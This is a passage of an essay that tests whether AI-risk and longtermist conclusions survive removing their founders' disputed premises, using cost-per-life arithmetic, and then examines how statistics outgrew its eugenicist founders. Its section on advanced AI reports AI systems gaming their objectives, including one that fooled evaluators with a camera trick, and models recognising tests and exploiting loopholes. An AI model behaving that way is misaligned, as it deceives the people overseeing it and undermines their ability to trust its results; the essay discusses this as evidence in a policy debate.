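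Gebru thinks the newcomers joined an existing ideology. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quotes her as saying in May of that year that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. Her evidence was that he was writing about "rogue AI" and prominently citing people like Bostrom. The article adds that he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and describes the letter as rooted in longtermism.

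The citation shows that Bengio had read Bostrom and thought him worth citing, but not that he wants posthumans to fill the galaxy. Brennan's distinction between joining a conversation and sharing everyone's beliefs fits him well. But the strongest version of Gebru's reply doesn't depend on his holding those beliefs. A scientist who is suddenly frightened by her own field needs words for that fear, and in 2023 Bostrom's were readily available. In adopting them, she might also pick up a habit of ranking extinction above the harms that Gebru studies.

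Torres goes further in the interview with Hendrix, claiming that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI, because believers started the leading companies. If so, the extropians' heirs helped build the systems that frightened Hinton. His observations would still be his own, though. What a model can do doesn't depend on what its makers hoped for, and Hinton was better placed than almost anyone to judge what these systems were doing.

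One way to decide between the accounts is to look for borrowed ideas. Scholars work out which medieval scribe copied from which by looking for shared mistakes, since two scribes can both copy a passage correctly from different originals but are unlikely to invent the same error. Hinton's point about copies of an AI model sharing what they learn seems to come from his own research. But his explanation of why a capable machine might become dangerous is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control, so a machine would tend to seek it. Bostrom and others had been saying this for years. Hinton could have worked it out alone, since it isn't a strange idea, but he can't count as a fully independent source for it. It seems fairest to treat him and Bengio as separate sources on how fast the technology is moving, and as only partly separate on what would happen next.

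Checking whether a researcher's views came before their funding can help show whether the money explains the views. In 2025 Bengio started a non-profit organisation, LawZero, with backers including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Their support can't explain a fear he had published two years earlier, though it might affect what he works on now. Similarly, the textbook that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote with Peter Norvig discussed in the mid-1990s what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

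People who never met the community would provide better evidence. Someone could interview machine-learning researchers in countries where it has few forums, student groups or donors, and ask what they think of the danger and when they began to think it. If they became worried at about the same time and for similar technical reasons, Gebru's explanation would look much weaker. If hardly any of them had become worried, the community's influence would be hard to deny, even if its arguments were good. Someone could also ask Bengio whether the contented billion years on Earth would be a catastrophe. If he said yes, Gebru would have far better evidence than a citation of Bostrom that he had joined the bundle.

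## Removing the inherited assumptions to see what still stands

Even if Gebru is right that Bengio has joined the TESCREAL bundle, a reader could still test whether his worry about AI depends on the disputed part of Bostrom's outlook. The reader would write out the argument for the worry, delete the premise that critics trace to the field's founders, and check whether the remaining premises still support the conclusion. The same test can be applied to the field's other commitments, such as spending more on pandemic prevention.

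Someone can remove a premise from an argument without denying it, for example by leaving out posthumans while still hoping for them. A conclusion that loses its support when the premise is removed may still be true, because the premise may be true, but its defenders now have to argue for that premise. If the conclusion is still supported, a critic can completely debunk the founders' premise without weakening the case for the conclusion.

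Deciding which assumptions to leave out is harder. The extropians' own contribution was a future full of posthumans and digital minds. The idea that ordinary future people matter also came from Sagan and Parfit, so a test that leaves out all future people removes more than the extropians added. Any conclusion that passes this severe test will also hold when only posthumans are left out.

### Two programmes at the same price

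If a programme costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, it saves an average of 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive, at $12,500 each. American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars for each death they prevent, so the programme is very good value by their standard.

A second programme also costs $10 billion but cuts the risk by only one chance in a billion. On average it saves 8 people now alive, at $1.25 billion each, which no government would pay.

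Counting future people changes the second result. In 2013 Bostrom supposed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which gives about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He also estimated that there could be at least 10⁵² lives if computers throughout the reachable universe ran human-like minds.

| Lives counted | Cost per life if the programme cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 | Cost per life if it cuts the risk by 1 in a billion |
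|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people now alive | $12,500 | $1.25 billion |
| 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth | 1 cent | $1,000 |
| 10⁵² future lives, mostly digital | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |

Only the second programme depends on counting future lives, and it doesn't need digital minds, since counting ordinary people on Earth brings its cost down to $1,000 a life. The larger number matters for programmes that would barely reduce the risk. Bostrom wrote that even if his estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. By his own figures, the answer should be ten billion times larger. His argument works equally well with either answer, which is a reason to be wary of arguments that use numbers this large.

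The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death is $11.8 million. If we apply that figure to everyone in the world, a $10 billion programme has to save about 850 people to break even, which means cutting the risk of extinction by about one in ten million. Programmes that do better than this are worth their cost for the benefit to people now alive, and the rest are worth it only if we also count the benefit to future people.

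But many people in the field say that preventing extinction is not just worth the money but among the best things anyone can do. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The first programme therefore does less good per dollar than bed nets, though it looks excellent by a transport regulator's standards. To match the nets by saving only people now alive, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by one in 4,000.

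### A case that leaves out the future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply this kind of test to government policy. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. Shulman is an insider who wrote the paper on embryo selection with Bostrom, but he and Thornley set out their calculation so that anyone can check it.

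They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's risk estimates for the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. These combine to about 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would then be about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

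Next they list measures that the US government could fund, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, discounting the benefit by 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, whose share of the benefit alone would be $517 billion.

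These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main value for a life, and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Their least certain number is how much the measures would reduce the risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, which differ in whatever we are unsure about. They claim the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This thought experiment makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it.

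The benefits also depend on how large the risk is. If the real risk were a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, and the same measures removed the same share of it, the benefits would be about $65 billion on their cautious assumptions and $805 billion on their generous ones. The list would then be worth $400 billion only on the generous assumptions. Shulman and Thornley therefore still rely on the field's view of the danger, even though they have removed the founders' view of the future. Ord was a colleague of Bostrom's in Oxford, and two of the other sources they cite are a survey at a conference that Bostrom's institute held in 2008 and a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. A critic can reasonably ask for the argument to be tested again without the field's own risk estimates.

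Shulman and Thornley give an argument for pandemic measures, in a footnote, that doesn't depend on any beliefs about engineered viruses or human extinction. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 seem to happen about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their measures would cost. A sceptic could still doubt that measures such as waste water monitoring and vaccines would reduce the risk that much.

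### What a long future is worth

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count and that more happy lives are better, but he thinks the numbers mostly don't support the field's conclusions. This is because the usual calculations assume that if humanity survives this century's dangers, it will enjoy the whole of the future.

If the risk of extinction were 20 percent per century, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries, and Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would shrink to 4 billion. Even a risk of 1 percent per century would leave only about 100 billion.

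This greatly weakens the case for the second $10 billion programme. If the programme lowers the risk in this century alone and the risk stays at 20 percent afterwards, it saves about 5 lives in the future Bostrom describes, at $2 billion each. If the risk in every century is 0.1 percent, it saves about 1,000, at $10 million each, which is close to what American regulators would pay to save a life.

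Thorstad calls the neglect of these later dangers a mistake about background risk. He finds it in a well-known paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on a $250 billion investment in biosecurity. They estimated the chance of a biological catastrophe in three ways. Under the most alarming estimate, the investment would buy a year of future life for between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century and assumes that the money reduces biological risk only in this century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. Many governments would pay that for a year of life, but it is more than the roughly $100 that Thorstad gives for the best global health charities. Under the least alarming estimate, the same changes raise the cost from at most $1,600 to as much as $3.1 million. But the model counts only the benefit of preventing extinction, so it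 leaves out the benefit of preventing much likelier pandemics that would kill millions without causing extinction.

Thorstad also thinks that estimates of future population are too high. They usually assume that Earth, or the galaxy, will be about as full as it could be, whereas most demographers expect the population to peak this century and then decline. If women go on having an average of 1.66 children each, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that projections over centuries deserve some doubt, but the assumption that people will have as many children as the planet can feed is also doubtful.

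In another paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely have *less* reason to think that preventing it has enormous value. Someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead if she survives, should do a great deal to stay safe. If she instead faced that risk every day for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and would do better to enjoy the time she had.

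Defenders can answer that humanity is in the first situation, living through a short "time of perils" that will give way to much greater safety once we learn to manage our technology. This view goes back to Sagan. By Thorstad's calculations, if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life, but it is worth less than half a century if the danger lasts twenty centuries.

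Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks Ord says too little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have on clean air. Thorstad replies that most of the risk comes from new technology rather than from consumption. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

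He leaves out one argument, that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Singularitarians have long hoped for this. The critics' history is useful here because a reader who knows it will notice when an estimate of the value of the future depends on a machine that makes us permanently safe, and will ask for evidence that such a machine is likely.

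Longtermists have a simpler reply, which is that nobody can be certain the danger will continue for ever. If there is even one chance in 1,000 that humanity will soon become safe and live out Bostrom's billion years, the expected number of future lives is 10¹³, and the second programme saves 10,000 of them at $1 million each. The arithmetic is correct, but the whole case for the programme now depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. Changing it to one in a million would raise the cost to $1 billion a life.

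### Which commitments survive

Pandemic prevention passes the test easily, as the Covid calculation shows. Preventing nuclear war also passes, and it becomes more important relative to the field's other concerns when we leave out future people. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 percent, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 percent. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run will therefore give it less attention than someone who simply wants to prevent billions of deaths.

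Some of the nuclear estimates come from outside the field. Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for his work on cryptography, estimated a yearly chance of 0.02 to 0.5 percent that a war between the United States and Russia would start from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so the number of people who would starve is uncertain. Shulman expects a milder nuclear winter than some researchers do, but he and Thornley still expect deaths in the billions.

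Settling space does much worse. Suppose 10,000 people lived in a colony that could survive anything that happened on Earth. At Shulman and Thornley's rate of 1.85 percent per decade, the colony would save an average of 185 of them in its first ten years. At $11.8 million each, those lives are worth $2.2 billion, a small part of what settling Mars would cost. The colony would be worth much more if its inhabitants could rebuild civilisation, but the same is true of a well-stocked bunker. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such refuges.

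The grander hope of filling the galaxy depends on the founders' premise that there ought to be a vast number of people or posthumans, and on some optimistic assumptions about engineering. Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health as long as the risk of extinction stays below about 1.3 percent per century. If settlers need a thousand years to develop each planet before moving on to the next, that threshold falls to about 0.15 percent.

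The field ranks extinction as far worse than any other catastrophe, and that ranking also depends on valuing the future. Parfit compares a war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. Today, the first would leave about 80 million survivors. If only people now alive count, the second is about 1 percent worse. Anyone who thinks it is thousands of times worse must care about something besides the people killed.

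A reader can think extinction is especially bad without accepting the extropians' ideas about posthumans, or even counting future lives. *High risk, low reward* mentions philosophers who point to the end of every culture and family, or to the projects nobody would finish. Ordinary people's views also seem to depend on how they picture the future. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life now. But the claim that extinction is *astronomically* worse depends on large numbers of future lives and on a future safe enough for them to exist.

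### Advanced AI

In the 1990s, people on the extropian list had to argue about intelligent machines with none to examine. Researchers have since recorded many cases of AI systems getting a high score in ways their designers didn't intend. Shulman and Thornley mention one that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that used a camera trick to convince people that a robot hand was completing its task. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a model to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the model still played skilfully but kept heading right.

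These examples come from games and simulations, but official reviews now cover systems that millions of people use. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired with advisers from some thirty countries, found that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests. It also said that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help amateurs make biological weapons. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI altogether.

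Bengio's role matters little to these findings, because anyone with access to a model can repeat the tests. Biological weapons are a danger if a malicious person has a helpful AI assistant, so the argument for that risk also doesn't depend on a theory about what superintelligent machines would want.

This evidence would remain if the mailing lists had never existed. It shows that developers sometimes fail to give a system the goal they intended, and that tests can miss this. An argument from this evidence to human extinction needs further premises, such as that much more capable systems will come, that they will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that people won't stop them in time. The founders did a lot to develop the premise about seeking power, but it doesn't assume anything about posthumans or the value of the far future, so it remains after the deletion test and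 readers have to judge it on its merits.

Making AI systems more secure therefore seems worth paying for even if only people now alive count, but nobody knows how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) modeled someone who cares nothing for future generations. He starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. He ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year for about a decade.

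That would be over $2 trillion a year in the United States. Shulman and Thornley, who also leave out future generations, allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a decade. The gap arises mainly because they priced a particular set of projects, whereas Jones asked how much would be worth spending if additional money kept reducing the risk. Ethical differences explain little of it. In his main case, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, but he has no data from which to estimate this. In a third of his runs, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very low, spending did little to reduce it, or both. The runs assumed a risk of between 0 and 2 percent. That is well below the 5 or 10 percent that the typical AI researcher gave in a large survey he cites, although Shulman and Thornley warn that answers to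 an earlier survey of this kind changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

Slowing AI down is different because people now alive might lose by it. Suppose advanced AI would lead to medicines that prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then mean 10 million more deaths, so it is worthwhile for people now alive only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives also count, a cut of one in a billion is enough. In earlier work, Jones found that people who expect AI to lengthen their own lives might reasonably accept quite large risks to get it. The extropians, who hoped to live to see the future, would have understood this. The case for slowing down can still succeed without counting future people, but it needs evidence that the risk is substantial and that waiting would reduce it.

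### What the critics can say in reply

Critics may object that the test checks only whether the field's present conclusions need the founders' premises, although the founders also influenced which conclusions anyone thought to test. A researcher who removes posthumans from an argument for AI safety research won't discover a danger that nobody in the field has looked for.

The objection is strongest when it concerns evidence. Suppose two kinds of AI failure are equally common, but 100 researchers look for the first and 2 look for the second, and each researcher finds one case a year. After a year there will be 100 documented cases of the first and 2 of the second. All the cases will be real, but a newcomer might conclude that the first failure is fifty times more common. Similarly, if donors who worry about machines seizing power pay for most of the research on how AI systems behave, a lot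 will be published about deception and rather less about the people who label the data. The number of recorded cases is therefore poor evidence of which danger is greater, unless somebody also reports how hard people looked for each.

Choosing what to measure has a similar effect. Because Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, their main calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing an event that kills 50 million. They point this out and say it makes their estimate too low. But someone who used the same threshold to decide which problems to work on would overlook many wars and famines and all the harms that Gebru studies.

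Assumptions can also limit which remedies people consider. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer, although he has studied elsewhere whether the technology is worth its risks. The remedies Shulman and Thornley list for AI are technical research and governance work. Neither calculation includes the remedy that Gebru and Torres recommend, which is to stop trying to build general systems and to make tools for defined tasks instead.

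The method doesn't rule out Gebru and Torres's remedy of building only specialised tools. Ord's figure for AI comes to about 1 percent per decade, if we treat it as a risk that everyone dies. Suppose the remedy would halve that risk for the next ten years. Among 330 million Americans, it would save about 1.65 million lives on average, worth some $19 trillion at the Department of Transportation's main value. The country could then give up nearly $2 trillion a year, or about 7 percent of its GDP, and the benefits would still exceed the losses, unless general systems would have saved a great many lives in the meantime. Gebru and Torres wouldn't argue this way, because they don't share the field's fear of extinction, but a researcher who accepts Ord's figure has no obvious reason to exclude their remedy from the comparison.

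## Statistics and human genetics after eugenics

The reading list on DAIR's page about the TESCREAL bundle includes *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, an essay in which Clayton (2020) argued that nobody can separate statistics from the three eugenicists who did most to create it: Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher.

Critics can fairly raise this comparison, and it is probably the best available test of whether a field can outgrow its founders. Linking existential-risk research to eugenics takes several disputed steps through transhumanism, but these three men were eugenicists and said so in print. Others, including many who hated eugenics, have also had about a century to try out the three men's methods.

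### What Galton, Pearson and Fisher built

Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted to know how far talent runs in families, so he studied the variation that other users of statistics were trying to get rid of. An astronomer who measured a star's position ten times wanted the one true value and regarded the scatter as error, but someone who hopes to breed from exceptional people has to study the scatter. In *Hereditary Genius*, a 1981 book review named after one of Galton's books, the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards quotes Galton as saying that these errors "were the very things I wanted to preserve and to know about".

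Talent is hard to measure, so Galton used height. In 1886 he published figures for 928 grown-up children of 205 couples. He scaled up the women's heights by 8 percent and averaged each couple's heights. When a couple was 3 inches above average, their children were only about 2 inches above average. He called this "regression towards mediocrity" and attributed it to children inheriting partly from more distant ancestors, who were mostly ordinary.

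But the figures also show regression in the other direction. Children who are 3 inches above average have parents who are only about 1 inch above it, and the children can't have caused that. Regression happens whenever two quantities are imperfectly related, no matter which comes first. Galton soon found a single number for the strength of such a relation, the correlation. Here it is the square root of the product of the two slopes, two-thirds and one-third, which is about 0.47. A correlation of 1 means that each height exactly determines the other, and 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other with a straight line.

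Nothing in this arithmetic refers to parents or breeding. In 1888 Galton used correlation to compare people's heights with the lengths of their forearms.

Pearson, a mathematician at University College London (UCL), turned these ideas into a discipline. He developed the formula for correlation that students still learn and the chi-squared test, which checks whether counts differ from what a theory predicts by more than chance would explain. In 1911 he became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics, a post Galton funded in his will.

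Fisher, who took over the chair in 1933, was the most original of the three. He invented the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of measurements among its possible causes. At Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, he worked out how to design experiments. A farmer who puts fertiliser on his best field will think it works better than it does, so Fisher told researchers to choose the plots at random. Medical researchers testing a drug now choose at random which patients receive it, for the same reason.

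Fisher was also a committed eugenicist from his student days. ProSocial World (2021) describes a talk he gave in Cambridge in 1911, when he was 21, in which he imagined combining the qualities of Shakespeare and Darwin in a single race and "breeding true to them". The Eugenics Education Society later paid him £100 a year for a quarter of his time, plus his weekly train fare to London. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues report in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that he wrote his most famous paper on genetics in the society's offices.

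### Whether eugenics affected the mathematics

Eugenics clearly gave these men a reason to study statistics. Historians disagree about whether their statistics would have turned out differently if they had had other aims. In *Statistics in Britain 1865-1930* (1981), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie claimed that eugenics affected the content of their work and not just their motives. His best example is a quarrel between Pearson and his former assistant, Udny Yule, about how to measure association in a table like this one, which uses invented figures for 600 pairs of brothers.

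| | Younger brother bright | Younger brother dull |
|---|---|---|
| **Older brother bright** | 200 | 100 |
| **Older brother dull** | 100 | 200 |

Yule multiplied the numbers along each diagonal, then divided the difference between the two products by their sum, which here gives (40,000 − 10,000) / (40,000 + 10,000), or 0.6. Pearson assumed that "bright" and "dull" were two halves of a continuous, bell-shaped scale and estimated the correlation on that hidden scale, which here is 0.5.

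Pearson's method allowed him to compare intelligence with height. The correlation between brothers was about 0.5 for both, and in 1903 he argued from similar figures that people inherit mental qualities as strongly as physical ones. Yule, who had no eugenic programme, objected in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (1912) that many categories, such as death from smallpox, have no underlying scale.

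MacKenzie's explanation seems right to me as far as it goes. Pearson needed a number he could compare with a correlation between heights, and a eugenicist had more reason than Yule to want one. But people can use the coefficient without sharing the need that led Pearson to it. Psychologists still use it for yes-or-no questionnaires when the answers plausibly reflect a scale of opinion. Pearson's serious mistake came after the calculation, when he attributed the resemblance between brothers to heredity, although brothers usually grow up in the same house.

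MacKenzie's claim is weaker for much of Pearson's other work. In the 1890s Pearson developed several of his methods to analyse crab measurements taken by his friend, the zoologist Raphael Weldon. He illustrated the chi-squared test with dice and roulette. The historian M. Eileen Magnello distinguishes Pearson's biometric research from the work of Galton's Eugenics Record Office, which Pearson took over after Weldon died. The data for one of his studies of schoolchildren took five years to collect and two more to prepare for analysis, and he thought this too slow for what Galton wanted.

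Fisher's work is even harder for MacKenzie to explain through eugenics, and he conceded that the novelty of Fisher's statistical theory must generally have some other explanation. In 1916 Pearson, as a journal editor, refused to publish Fisher's note criticising another author's method, and challenged him to defend an older method instead. Edwards thinks Fisher's major 1922 paper was probably his response, an attempt to justify his own method in terms Pearson would accept. If so, this dispute influenced modern statistics more directly than any eugenic belief did.

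Edwards goes too far, though, when he says that Fisher's eugenics grew out of his science and not the other way round, because Fisher's own account of his reasons suggests otherwise. Fisher told his audience in 1911 that he had devoted himself almost entirely to the two lines of research "of particular interest in Eugenics".

In *Emancipation through interaction*, Louçã (2009) argues that eugenics brought several sciences together and provided the impulse and institutions for modern statistics, and that ideas from biology later freed statistics and the social sciences from eugenics. On this view, a bad cause can fund good research institutions, and their later work depends on who works there and what problems they bring.

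Clayton thinks eugenics still influences statistics. He argues that significance testing, which researchers in many sciences use to decide whether a result counts, has some faults left over from its use in looking for racial differences. In *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics* (2024), he added a similar complaint about correlation, which he thinks researchers still overuse.

Significance tests have real faults. A significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If two groups of 100,000 people differ by 0.2 points in average IQ, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, chance would produce a difference that large only about three times in 1,000. A researcher could therefore report a "significant" difference that is far too small to matter to anyone, and a eugenicist might well find that useful.

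But other people found the tests convenient too. William Gosset, who devised one of the most popular in 1908, worked for the Guinness brewery and wanted to draw conclusions from small samples of barley and beer. Journal editors also have a use for a rule that sorts results into significant and not significant. To show that eugenics explains why the faults persist, Clayton would need to find that researchers misuse the tests more where eugenicists had more influence. In 2016, the American Statistical Association warned researchers against relying on a threshold for significance, for reasons that do not depend on Fisher's character.

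Some statisticians judge their subject more harshly. In *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), one of them responded to an article of the same title by the historian Richard Evans, and called racism in statistics "not just a side hustle but the main gig". That may be a fair description of the journal Pearson founded, the *Annals of Eugenics*, which he subtitled *A Journal for the Scientific Study of Racial Problems*, but I don't think it is a good description of Gosset's work on barley or Fisher's work on fertiliser.

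### Opponents using the same methods

Fisher's most famous paper, published in 1918, explained how continuous differences between people, such as in height, could result from many genes acting together. It also divided this variation into genetic and other causes, and attributed little of it to the environment. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, point out that the paper never mentions eugenics. The historian Bernard Norton called the paper a "stunning contribution to eugenics". Both are right. The following year, Fisher himself concluded that changing who had children would improve a population more lastingly than changing how people lived.

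Lionel Penrose used the same mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion. He was a Quaker who had studied psychology in Vienna before qualifying as a doctor. In 1945 he succeeded Fisher as Galton Professor of Eugenics, over Fisher's objections. His earlier published survey of 1,280 people in an institution at Colchester had found that mental disability had many causes, some of them environmental.

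Fisher's theory gives a correlation of 0.5 between parent and child if genes' effects add up, people choose partners at random and the environment makes no difference. But people don't choose partners at random. If the correlation between spouses' intelligence is 0.5, for instance, the correlation between parent and child should rise to 0.75. Penrose thought the observed correlations, which were close to 0.5, were far from what a purely additive theory would predict. He added that relatives share a home as well as genes, so the purely genetic part was probably smaller than the observed figure. He concluded that a slight improvement in the environment could easily outweigh the effect of some families having more children than others.

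In an earlier argument about sterilisation, people also used the same mathematics for opposite purposes. Suppose a disability appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene, and 100 people in every 10,000 have the disability. If none of them has children, the number falls to 83 after one generation and 59 after three. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take 90 generations, because most copies of the gene are in healthy people who have only one.

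In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett used the same reasoning to estimate that it would take about 8,000 years to make "feeble-mindedness" very rare. The estimate delighted opponents of eugenics, though Punnett was a eugenicist and only wanted a faster method. In 1924 Fisher replied that even on Punnett's assumptions, one generation would reduce the number of cases by about 17 percent. The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of his article in support of a bill to legalise voluntary sterilisation. Parliament defeated the bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

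Fisher and Punnett's opponents could all do the calculation correctly, but they disagreed about whether a 17 percent fall was worth having and what a government should be allowed to do to people to achieve it. The main factual assumption was wrong, because "feeble-mindedness" isn't a single condition caused by a single gene, as Fisher himself pointed out.

Other users had politics that Fisher disliked. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who helped create the same mathematical theory of evolution, was a communist, though he remained open to a socialist kind of eugenics. Woodard's *The Statistical Cloud of Race* describes how Lancelot Hogben, who knew statistics thoroughly, attacked the Eugenics Society. P. C. Mahalanobis used random sampling to organise a national survey in India, with Fisher's strong support.

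Fisher's students show that a founder can pass on his training without his aims. Bodmer studied under him at Cambridge after coming to Britain as a refugee from Nazi Germany. He and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza later analysed data on IQ and family size, and found that the data no longer supported the simple pattern Fisher had feared, in which less intelligent people have more children. Bostrom still listed much the same fear among his existential risks in 2002, although Bodmer and Cavalli-Sforza had already tested this inherited assumption.

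Critics can also judge Pearson's work by his own standards. In 1925 he and Margaret Moul published a study of Jewish immigrants' children in the *Annals of Eugenics* and concluded that the children were on average inferior to the native population. *Karl Pearson and eugenics* (2012) re-examines the study by the ethical and professional standards of statistics, and presents it as an example of how a talented scientist can produce misleading results. *Statistical prejudice* argues that Pearson's own findings should have led him to reject the idea that the children were inferior. A reader can follow either argument without knowing what Pearson thought of Jews, though knowing it may have led someone to check his work.

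In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher insisted that his conclusions about humanity were "strictly inseparable" from the general chapters. In the last five chapters, he blamed the fall of civilisations on the low birth rate of their ablest people. Biologists kept using the general chapters and mostly forgot those five. They could do this because his proofs about natural selection start from assumptions about genes and survival, so anyone can work through them without agreeing that able people ought to have larger families.

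Good methods don't eliminate bad aims, and anyone can use them, including people who share Fisher's aims or have worse ones. Aylward and colleagues reject the claim that eugenics declined because genetics improved. Fisher's mathematics was more sophisticated than Punnett's, and it made sterilisation look more promising. The man who murdered ten people in a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 cited genetics research in his manifesto, though he had badly misread it.

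### What the renamings changed

The *Annals of Eugenics* changed its name gradually. When Fisher became editor, he replaced Pearson's "Racial Problems" in the subtitle with "the Genetic Study of Human Populations". Penrose shortened this to *A Journal of Human Genetics*, and in 1954 he renamed the journal the *Annals of Human Genetics*. He wrote that in recent years it had consisted almost entirely of human genetics, so in this case the name followed a change in the contents.

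Bodmer and colleagues cite the new subtitle, which dropped the word "racial", as evidence that Fisher didn't support racial discrimination. This is weak evidence, because an editor can remove the word without changing his opinions about race. In 1952 Fisher told UNESCO that science gave "a firm basis for believing" that human groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development.

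Penrose refused to write letters on his department's "Eugenics" notepaper, and by 1963 he had persuaded UCL to rename the department the Department of Human Genetics and Biometry, despite legal difficulties with Galton's will. By then his laboratory had shifted from pedigrees and statistical surveys to medical and biological research. Its purpose had also changed, because Penrose thought genetics should help prevent and treat disease, not produce an elite.

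He could do all this partly because he had come from medicine and owed the eugenics movement nothing, and partly because Haldane's retirement in 1957 left him in charge. Professional societies could be much more timid. In 1934, when Haldane was president of the Genetical Society, members proposed letting its committee comment publicly on scientific questions about heredity so that it could answer Nazi claims about Jews. The motion lost by ten votes to five. Haldane despised the Nazis but feared splitting the society.

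Most of the public reckoning came much later. In 2018 UCL learned that people who called themselves race scientists had been holding a conference there for four years. It set up an inquiry into its history of eugenics, which reported in early 2020, but several members refused to sign the report because they thought it didn't go far enough. That June the college took Galton's and Pearson's names off two lecture theatres and a building, and in January 2021 it formally apologised. The conference shows that the 1963 change of name guaranteed little about the rest of the college, but it isn't evidence of what Penrose's successors in genetics believed.

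Also in June 2020, the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies, a North American body, retired the name of its Fisher lecture, which it still holds under another title. Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, decided to take down a window that, according to the University of Oxford's *A Backwards Book*, it had installed in 1989. The window showed a Latin square, a grid in which each colour appears once in every row and column, which Fisher had recommended for arranging experiments. Researchers still use Latin squares, and I know of no calls to abandon them.

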